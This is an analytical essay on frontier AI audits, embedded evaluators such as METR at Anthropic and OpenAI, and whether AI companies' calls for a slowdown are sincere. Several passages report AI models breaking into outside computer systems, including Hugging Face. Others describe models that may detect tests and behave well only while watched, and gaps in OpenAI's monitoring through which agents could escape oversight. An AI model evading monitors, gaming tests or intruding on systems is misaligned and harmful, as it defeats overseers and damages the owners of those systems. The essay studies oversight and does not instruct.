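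For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from leading AI companies and universities. The companies' research increasingly focused on training and testing models before release, with less attention to what happens once people use them, including persuasive or addictive features. Companies may study those problems privately, since research on what keeps customers using a product is commercially valuable.

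Every developer needs revenue, so they might all report much the same commercial measures, which would make those measures less useful for comparing motives. Developers would differ in their rules for weighing one measure against another, such as how bad a safety result must be to delay a launch that would raise revenue. Developers will object that publishing their figures helps rivals. They could reduce that problem by publishing the rule before a launch and the figures a year later, when rivals would gain less from them.

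## What can outside auditors find out?

Developers keep some of the most useful evidence about their conduct private, often for good reasons. A frontier AI audit lets outsiders check that evidence without making it public. Auditors examine non-public information about a developer's safety and security, then publish their conclusions.

### What a frontier AI audit covers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives auditors two jobs. One is to verify a company's claims, such as how much computing power it used to train a model. The other is to evaluate the company's systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The second job matters because a company that has promised very little can keep all its promises and still be careless.

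The audit covers four kinds of risk: people misusing AI, AI behaving in ways its developer did not intend, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots.

The audit covers the whole company because a model can be dangerous before any customer uses it. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, so an auditor who tested only released products would have missed it. Even if a released model passes every test, its developer may guard it so poorly that thieves could copy it and remove its safeguards. Auditors therefore need to know how the company secures its computers and makes decisions, as well as how its models behave.

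Auditors need far more access than outside testers usually get. Brundage and colleagues want them to see the inner workings of models, the training process, and records of the company's decisions and how it divides its computing power. Auditors should also be able to interview staff. A few of them could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

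The proposal has four assurance levels, which indicate how far to trust an audit. At level 1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best of current practice and a sensible minimum for frontier developers. At level 2, auditors see more non-public information, take less on trust and look at the company as a whole. They think the leading developers should reach this level soon. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

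A company that tries to fool its auditors might therefore succeed for now. This especially matters for judging motives, because an insincere developer has the most reason to try. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, and those organisations would benefit if audits became common.

### From a claim to a published opinion

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. These reviews are narrower than the audits that Brundage and colleagues propose, but they go through similar steps:

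1. The company makes a claim that someone can check. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic claimed there was a very low risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development.
2. The company and the auditor agree on what the auditor will see and may publish.
3. The auditor gathers evidence. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied an unredacted report and other internal material, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR also interviewed staff for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).
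4. The auditor decides whether the evidence supports the claim.
5. The company points out factual errors and asks for any redactions.
6. The auditor publishes an opinion and explains how much it was able to see.

Anthropic had based its February claim partly on a survey about the use of its model. In the fourth step of its review, METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

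An auditor's opinion can go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues want each audit to list the assumptions behind its conclusions, and the conclusions to lapse when those assumptions stop being true. Otherwise, a company might keep citing a favourable opinion about a system it had since changed.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing goals their developer did not intend. Some of the argument's eight main claims are about the models, for instance that they probably don't have strong hidden abilities. Others are about Anthropic's defences, such as whether they would prevent a misaligned model from doing catastrophic harm. Anthropic rated the overall risk as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to *Anthropic's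 August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document.

METR assessed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called its review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing from Anthropic and kept all its conclusions.

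The auditors' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because its models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and to the training meant to give the models the right goals. If the models become more capable while the safeguards and training stay the same, the main reason for confidence disappears.

Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk had there been one. A clean test result is reassuring only if a misaligned model would probably have failed the test, and a model that can tell a test from real use can behave well until the test is over. Anthropic acknowledges this part of the problem, listing among the limitations of its argument the possibility that its models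 notice they are being tested more often than it believes.

METR's reviewers had access to the internal version, and some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold these examples, since they might help someone evade the monitoring. But the public version was more reassuring than the full one, and readers would not have known this without METR's review.

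### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic engaged the October reviewers before it announced a more ambitious arrangement, and they did not have the access that the new arrangement provides. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees now have Anthropic equipment and office space and can use internal tools. SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture also work with Anthropic as evaluators.

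A Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, gives more of the terms of METR's access. The METR team has about the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues. Anthropic has given up the right to veto what METR publishes, but it can still require redactions in certain categories, such as customers' data, legal advice and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

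The first results came out on November 5. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a respectable reason if faster rivals make everyone less safe, but such secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead.

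The public still learned something new from what remained. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate of the speedup just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was accurate, but few readers would have guessed from it how close the figure was to 2.

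METR published a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the same day. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Even preparing for an outside review can turn up problems. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 test records for cases in which its models entered real computer systems, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of records, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR. Those records contained a fourth case.

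OpenAI also plans to embed evaluators. METR has already run a pilot of deep access to the company's internal systems, and found several ways AI agents could have escaped monitoring. It estimated that only about 75% to 94% of the internal agent traffic from OpenAI's more capable models was eligible for monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR had not checked the fixes.

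### How embedded evaluators compare with bank supervisors

Anthropic compares its arrangement to regulators' practice of placing examiners inside the largest banks. Both kinds of outsider see a company's work day to day, but they have very different powers.

| | Bank examiners | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them? | The regulator | Anthropic |
| Can the company remove them? | No | Probably, since no law requires it to admit them |
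| Can they force changes? | Yes, through the regulator's legal powers | No |
| Can they publish what they find? | Generally not | Yes, apart from redactions |

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued in September that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company could not revoke. That seems right, but if Anthropic sent METR away after a critical report, customers and legislators would probably assume the worst. Anthropic could avoid some of this embarrassment by answering METR's questions more slowly or letting the arrangement expire.

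Legal authority doesn't guarantee that problems get fixed either. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, who had seen many of its problems but had not made it fix them in time. Bank examiners also usually work in secret. METR can speak publicly, but it can't order a company to change anything. A law could give evaluators the right to stay and to publish their findings, and give a regulator the power to act on them.

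### How audits fail

The best-known problem is that the client usually chooses and pays the auditor. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Andersen approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt, and Enron went bankrupt in 2001.

Anthropic says its evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR has mostly relied on donations instead of fees from the companies it assesses, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But METR still needs companies to give it access, and an evaluator with a reputation for harshness might get fewer invitations. Accenture is much too large to depend on Anthropic, but in December 2025 the two companies announced a partnership to sell AI services to businesses, so Accenture has a commercial interest in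 Anthropic's success.

Personal ties can affect an auditor's independence as much as money can. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw. But AI safety is a small field, and excluding everyone with friends at a frontier developer would also exclude many of the people who understand the work.

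An honest auditor can also miss a problem because the audit's scope is too narrow. The October review considered Anthropic's argument and evidence, not everything else the company knew. Even with much broader access, six people cannot read everything. After finding the fourth break-in, Anthropic searched about 481 million records. Six people each reading one record a minute around the clock would need about 150 years to read them all. Anthropic used its own model, Claude, for part of the search, and outside evaluators would also need AI tools to handle that much material. If they used the developer's model, they would be relying on the system they were checking.

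Auditors also lack standards. A financial auditor can compare a company's accounts with detailed rules, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. A developer may report good results on alignment tests when its training has only taught the model to do well on those tests. Companies also rarely make claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. Cotra supports outside evaluation but thinks that talk of "auditing" is premature.

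Finally, the public may never see the findings or the rules behind them. Critics have faulted the US government for keeping its framework for voluntary testing of AI models confidential. Some secrecy is sensible, since developers could train their models to pass tests they had seen, and details of dangerous abilities could help criminals. But if the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell what a company agreed to, or whether a tested model met a demanding standard, or any standard.

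### Can a weak audit do harm?

A weak audit can make people trust a company more than they should. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all developers have sound safeguards. A rigorous auditor approves 95% of those developers and 10% of the others, so a company with its approval has a 90% chance of having sound safeguards. A lax auditor approves 95% of the sound developers and 80% of the others, so its approval raises the chance only from 50% to 54%. Customers who cannot tell the two auditors apart may trust the lax auditor's clients as much as the rigorous auditor's. Legislators may also conclude that the industry is adequately supervised and leave it alone.

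Gyges makes a version of this argument against METR's role at Anthropic, saying the arrangement is suspicious enough to look like an attempt to evade real oversight. METR's published work answers part of this charge fairly well, since a company that wanted automatic approval would have little use for an evaluator that calls its risk report far from adequate. The charge would be more serious if companies began to advertise that they "have independent auditors" and people stopped reading what the auditors wrote.

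Imperfect audits can also find real faults and train people to do better audits. The danger depends largely on whether auditors state the limits of their work, as METR did by disclosing how much Anthropic had redacted.

Brundage and colleagues propose several remedies for conflicts of interest. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms, so that companies could not shop around for a lenient auditor. People moving between developers and auditors would have to wait before starting the new job. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that Congress created after the Enron scandal to supervise accounting firms, could revoke the accreditation of auditors who did poor work.

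Good experimental evidence supports changing who pays auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment there in which some factories were randomly assigned auditors. A central fund paid these auditors, and other people rechecked some of their measurements. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the factories they audited polluted less.

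The same approach would be harder to use for AI. Someone can measure a factory's smoke again, but nobody has a comparable instrument for misalignment. Random assignment also needs a large supply of qualified auditors, and few organisations could assess a frontier developer today. Paying auditors from a common fund would be an easier first step.

Cotra's preferred remedy is for companies to publish more of the evidence itself, so that other researchers can argue about it and standards can develop. This would reduce the need to trust any one auditor, but companies would object that it helps their rivals.

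### What an audit can reveal about motive

Auditors can check what a company did and whether its claims are true. They might confirm that a developer delayed a launch by three weeks after a model failed a safety test, and that the model passed before release. This would show that the developer was careful on this occasion, but not why, since a company motivated by public benefit and one set on capturing the market could both have done the same.

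Some findings would bear more directly on motive:

- **Reasons for changing a launch date or a safeguard**, in messages and memos from before the decision. A record that managers loosened a safeguard because a rival was about to launch would be strong evidence of what they put first.
- **Forecasts of what each option would earn**, which could test Amodei's claim that Anthropic has given up revenue for its mission.
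- **Warnings from safety staff**, and what executives did about them.
- **Computing power that safety teams asked for, and how much they got.** A company that cuts their share whenever a launch is close shows which work it considers expendable.

The auditor would have to choose which records to read, because a company could easily select flattering ones. Even a random sample can mislead. Suppose a developer made 200 important decisions in a year and put sales ahead of safety in five of them. An auditor who reads the records of 20 of these decisions, chosen at random, has a 59% chance of seeing none of the five. The auditor would do better to read the records of every decision in which safety staff had objected, since these are the cases where purpose and profit are most likely to conflict.

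METR's published assessments of Anthropic cover how dangerous its models are, how well it monitors them and how fast its research is moving. They do not cover why the company changed a particular launch date or safeguard. The embedded team may learn the reasons, since Anthropic's staff can talk to it freely. But its access is similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessors, who do not necessarily see board papers, revenue forecasts or correspondence with investors. The public learned from the *New York Times*, not an auditor, that OpenAI executives had reportedly dismissed internal safety warnings.

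Records also reveal less when the people writing them expect an auditor to read them. Executives may write down the respectable reason for a delay and discuss a less respectable one by phone. Documents written before anyone expected an audit may therefore reveal more. Altman's 2015 email about getting to AI before Google became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. A court can order a company to hand over records that it would never choose to show an auditor.

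## How can one tell whether a call to slow down is sincere?

On September 12, 2026, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly backed him the same day. All four run businesses that a slowdown might help. Outsiders can test their statements against the companies' conduct over the following twelve weeks.

### Two readings of the September calls

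One reading is that the companies fear what they are building and cannot slow down alone. Anthropic had said much the same in June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. Anthropic conceded that one company could pause more easily than several, but thought a lone pause would mostly hand the lead to whoever carried on. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers, including Amodei, signed July's statement asking for government support.

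On the advantage reading, a slowdown is good business. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), a reprint from The Conversation, describes several ways the leading companies could gain:

- They could put off harsher laws, such as Senator Bernie Sanders' proposed ban on superintelligence.
- Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could keep smaller and Chinese competitors from catching up.
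- Overstretched companies could spend less on new models and earn more from the ones they have.
- Safety could serve as a public excuse if progress was stalling anyway.

The last explanation fits badly with the evidence that AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which METR assessed in November. Another possible motive is Anthropic's share sale, two months after the call. Talk of a product powerful enough to threaten humanity might excite investors, but it might also frighten them. Slower progress would also be an unusual promise to make to shareholders.

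A wish to protect a lead can explain only why the company that is ahead would call for a slowdown. An equal slowdown would have kept OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI behind Anthropic, yet their leaders endorsed it. Anyone who attributes the calls to competitive advantage therefore has to find another motive for each of these companies, such as relief from heavy spending, or assume that endorsing a slowdown had no downside for them.

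A company can fear the dangers of AI and also expect to profit from a slowdown. One test of its sincerity is whether it would still support a slowdown that hurt it more than its rivals. Outsiders can investigate this by examining the company's conduct, without knowing what its executives privately believe.

### The critics' arguments

Karpf grants that Amodei's concern is genuine but objects to letting him design the rules. Karpf writes that Anthropic has consistently called for regulation, but only the kind that gives it an advantage, since the government would require rivals to adopt testing and audits that Anthropic already has. He also doubts that embedded evaluators can stay independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that an evaluator who does similar work for a fifth of that will eventually apply for a job there, and that one who earns as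 much will probably depend on the same funders as Anthropic.

His point about pay is another reason to fund evaluators from a common pool. His point about advantage is less decisive, because a company that adopts a practice out of conviction will also want others to adopt it. A proposal is better evidence of motive if it would require Anthropic to do something it does not already do. Karpf also predicts that Anthropic will revise its proposals when they get in its way, and outsiders can check whether it does.

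The writer Cory Doctorow (2026), in *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses*, gives a more complete commercial explanation:

1. Customers can switch chatbots at almost no cost, so a company that stops improving its models loses them.
2. Each company therefore has to pay for a new model before the last one has earned back its cost.
3. The companies could escape by agreeing not to compete, but antitrust law forbids it. Chinese models that anyone can download are also only about four months behind.
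4. If the government accepts that superintelligence threatens everyone, it can permit the agreement and ban the Chinese models.

The first two steps describe a race much like the ones in the formal models, and companies in such a race would want a truce whether or not AI was dangerous. Doctorow has shown why the warning could be profitable, but that does not make it false. His explanation fits OpenAI better than Anthropic, because he says OpenAI's best customers had been moving to Claude. On the fourth step, Amodei asked Congress in his November essay for three bills on chip controls, according to Mowshowitz. The bills would hold back Chinese developers but would not ban Chinese models.

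Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and propose a way to organise safety talks in the meantime. Most of the antitrust specialists who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, although they welcomed guidance from regulators.

The strength of this objection depends on how broad the exemption is. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad one. The administration did not want a slowdown, so it had its own reason to reject the request.

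Narrower antitrust exemptions have been proposed. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a bill that Senators Banks and Schiff introduced in July to let developers share information about threats. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports another attempt to create an exemption. A company that wanted only a safer pace would get most of what it needed from a waiver that required a government official at meetings, published minutes and an expiry date. If the companies rejected such terms, Hanley and Rao's suspicion would seem much more justified.

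### Rules that only large companies can afford

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes regulation to serve itself instead of the public. Ben Horowitz's venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, has long warned of a related problem. In its policy newsletter, the firm argues that paperwork-heavy state laws on how companies build AI make it harder for start-ups to keep pace with larger companies. It would prefer laws against harmful uses of AI. Mills also mentions criticism from Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere.

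The arithmetic supports them if a rule applies to everyone. An audit that cost $20 million a year would take about 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 40% of the revenue of a start-up that earned $50 million. Exempting smaller companies can solve most of this problem. For a company above the $500 million revenue threshold in California's SB 53, the same audit would take at most 4% of revenue.

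An exemption for start-ups does not rule out capture. Anthropic's most serious rivals are large companies, and a rule that suited Anthropic's methods could still burden them more than Anthropic. Amodei answered the capture objection in a post on X, calling the equation of regulation with capture and concentrated power "an overly simplified picture of the world" and pointing out that many people see regulation as a limit on corporate power. That is true of regulation in general, but it doesn't show whether a particular bill would limit corporate power or entrench it.

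The critics have interests too. Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups that regulation might burden. Mike Masnick of the website Techdirt finds the firm's talk of defending "little tech" hollow, because its co-founder Marc Andreessen has sat on Meta's board for years. These interests don't refute the firm's argument about compliance costs, just as Anthropic's share sale doesn't refute Amodei's argument about danger.

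### Can a profitable warning be true?

In a well-known example from 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle described how Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays for moral reasons, while bootleggers supported them because the laws closed their legal competitors for a day. The bootleggers' profits had no bearing on whether the Baptists were right about drink. An AI company that calls for a slowdown can have both a moral motive and a commercial one.

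A financial interest makes a warning weaker evidence of danger. Suppose a company would warn the public 80% of the time if the danger was serious and 60% of the time if it was not, because warnings are good for business. Someone who thought serious danger was 50% likely should raise that estimate to 57% after hearing the warning. If the company would give the warning either way, the estimate should stay at 50%. It should fall only if companies are more likely to warn when the danger is slight, for instance because those with dangerous products keep quiet to avoid lawsuits. People who distrust those calling for a slowdown should therefore look for other evidence of danger, such as incident records and outside tests, instead of concluding that there is no danger.

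Another objection is that the companies could simply stop. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, complains that executives talk as if they were passive witnesses to a danger that somebody else should prevent. Gan's model partly supports him, since a company that slowed down alone reduced the risk, though it gave up almost all of its chance of winning. A company that fears the danger should be willing to give up at least some of that chance.

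### Predictions that separate the readings

The table lists six kinds of conduct that should be more common if the danger reading is right.

| Conduct | Danger reading | Advantage reading |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting limits that bind the leader most | The leader accepts them because its models are the most dangerous | The leader wants an equal slowdown, which preserves its lead |
| Acting before rivals do | The company bears some of the cost at once | It waits until everyone has to act |
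| Backing rules that exempt small developers | It wants rules for companies that could cause a catastrophe | It wants small rivals to bear the costs too |
| Opposing immunity from liability | It accepts lawsuits as another reason for care | It offers to accept rules in return for protection from lawsuits |
| Accepting auditors who can publish | It wants outsiders to find and report faults | It controls what they see or say |
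| Keeping the position when it turns costly | It repeats the call after selling its shares or losing its lead | It weakens or drops the call |

None of these tests is perfect. The first, for example, works only when applied to the leader, because a company that is far behind may call for limits on the leader out of pure self-interest.

### What the companies did next

The largest sacrifice Anthropic has reported since September is a delay to its next model. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company put off pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, by at least six weeks. The main purposes were to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies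 are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead was three months, the delay used up about half of it.

But outsiders have only Amodei's word for the original schedule, and large projects often run late for ordinary reasons. Protecting the weights also protects Anthropic's property. The delay is some evidence against the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa's view of Anthropic's June proposal. He said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that he thought Amodei wanted to continue "full speed ahead". But AI had by then nearly doubled the pace of Anthropic's research, so the company could lose six weeks and still be moving faster than a year earlier.

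Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones. A rule like this binds the leader most, since only the leader regularly advances the frontier. It also slows research very little. If each new model makes research 10% faster than the last one did, a 14-day wait sets research back by 1.4 days. Amodei presents the rule as an experimental first step towards a speed limit, and a longer wait would be a better test of sincerity.

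Anthropic has let the auditor METR publish without a veto, though with heavy redactions. It is also in early talks about evaluation with Hugging Face, which would have little reason to be lenient about AI agents after the break-in.

OpenAI had argued in June that no single company should decide the pace of AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), so Altman's support for common limits in September fit its earlier position. He also promised outside evaluators "employee level" access. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI with limited access, checking whether models try to undermine human control. Apollo may explain publicly what it could not examine. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with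 OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests.

According to MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), this access appears much more restrictive than Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees and notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord without mentioning Altman's pledge. He also credits the company with voluntarily inviting capable assessors. A short trial may be a sensible start, so OpenAI could still keep the pledge.

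The next table compares the record in early December. Empty cells mark a lack of clear public evidence.

| Conduct | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits that bind the leader most | Lotz reports the 14-day wait | Proposed that developers justify each frontier training run | |
| Acting before rivals | Lotz reports the six-week delay | Paused some training in August and again in September | |
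| Exempting small developers | Supported SB 53, which largely exempts them | Opposed SB 53, according to the AI Safety Index | |
| Opposing immunity | Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's view that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from liability | | |
| Auditors who can publish | METR could publish its conclusions but not most of its key evidence | Apollo Research and Transluce plan to publish | Signed the accord, which requires an outside auditor but not publication |
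| Keeping the position | Repeated its call after the share sale, but had drafted a bill that critics found weak | Mowshowitz finds the evaluators' access weaker than Altman promised | |

The entries on small developers are weak evidence, because a company can support or oppose SB 53 for reasons unrelated to its exemption. Amodei's position on liability covers lawsuits by people AI has harmed, but not the antitrust suits by customers that a waiver might protect Anthropic from.

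Google's signature on the accord is weak evidence that it supports a slowdown, because Meta signed too, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had taken a different position from those calling for one. According to SmarterX, he argued in an article that the defining question is who gets to use superintelligence, not whether it arrives.

### How far the record should move a reader

A sceptic might give the danger reading a 10% chance for each company, while a trusting reader might give it 80%. The next table uses illustrative judgements of how many times more likely each piece of conduct is under the danger reading than under the advantage reading. A 1 means the evidence favours neither reading. Multiplying the numbers combines the evidence from different pieces of conduct.

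| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits that bind the leader most | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Acting before rivals | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Exempting small developers | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Opposing immunity | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Auditors who can publish | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Keeping the position | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| **Combined** | **2.25** | **1.1** | **1** |
| Sceptic moves from 10% to | 20% | 11% | 10% |
| Trusting reader moves from 80% to | 90% | 82% | 80% |

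The two readers' estimates remain far apart, and Anthropic's result is sensitive to the assumptions. Someone who thinks its November essay made up for the weak draft bill would replace the 0.5 with 1, which raises the sceptic's estimate to 33%. But the favourable items may not be independent. If a single decision to look responsible before new laws arrived produced all of them, only the largest of them should count. The combined figure is then 2 × 0.5 = 1, and neither reader should change their estimate. On the same assumption, OpenAI's figure falls to 0.75, which lowers the sceptic's estimate to 8% and the trusting reader's to 75%.

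It would take much stronger evidence to bring the two readers together. If Anthropic did something twenty times more likely under the danger reading than otherwise, the sceptic's new estimate for the company would rise from 20% to 83%. A long pause that let a rival take the lead might qualify, especially if evaluators had seen internal forecasts of what Anthropic would lose. Support for a binding limit that Anthropic would reach before anyone else might also qualify. Amodei has written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. A sceptic could reasonably ask the company to publish in advance which test results would convince it of that.

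If a reader were 90% confident that the call was sincere, evidence of conduct twenty times as likely from a company seeking an advantage as from a sincere one would lower that confidence to 31%. Such evidence might include internal messages showing that Anthropic had timed its call to help the share sale, or that it was privately seeking the immunity it opposes in public. Ending METR's access after a critical report, or dropping the 14-day wait as soon as a rival caught up, would also count heavily against Anthropic's sincerity.

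OpenAI's sincerity will be easier to judge when Apollo's four-month pilot ends, probably around March 2027. Offering the access that Altman promised would make the pilot look like a first step, while letting the arrangement lapse would give even trusting readers reason to reconsider.
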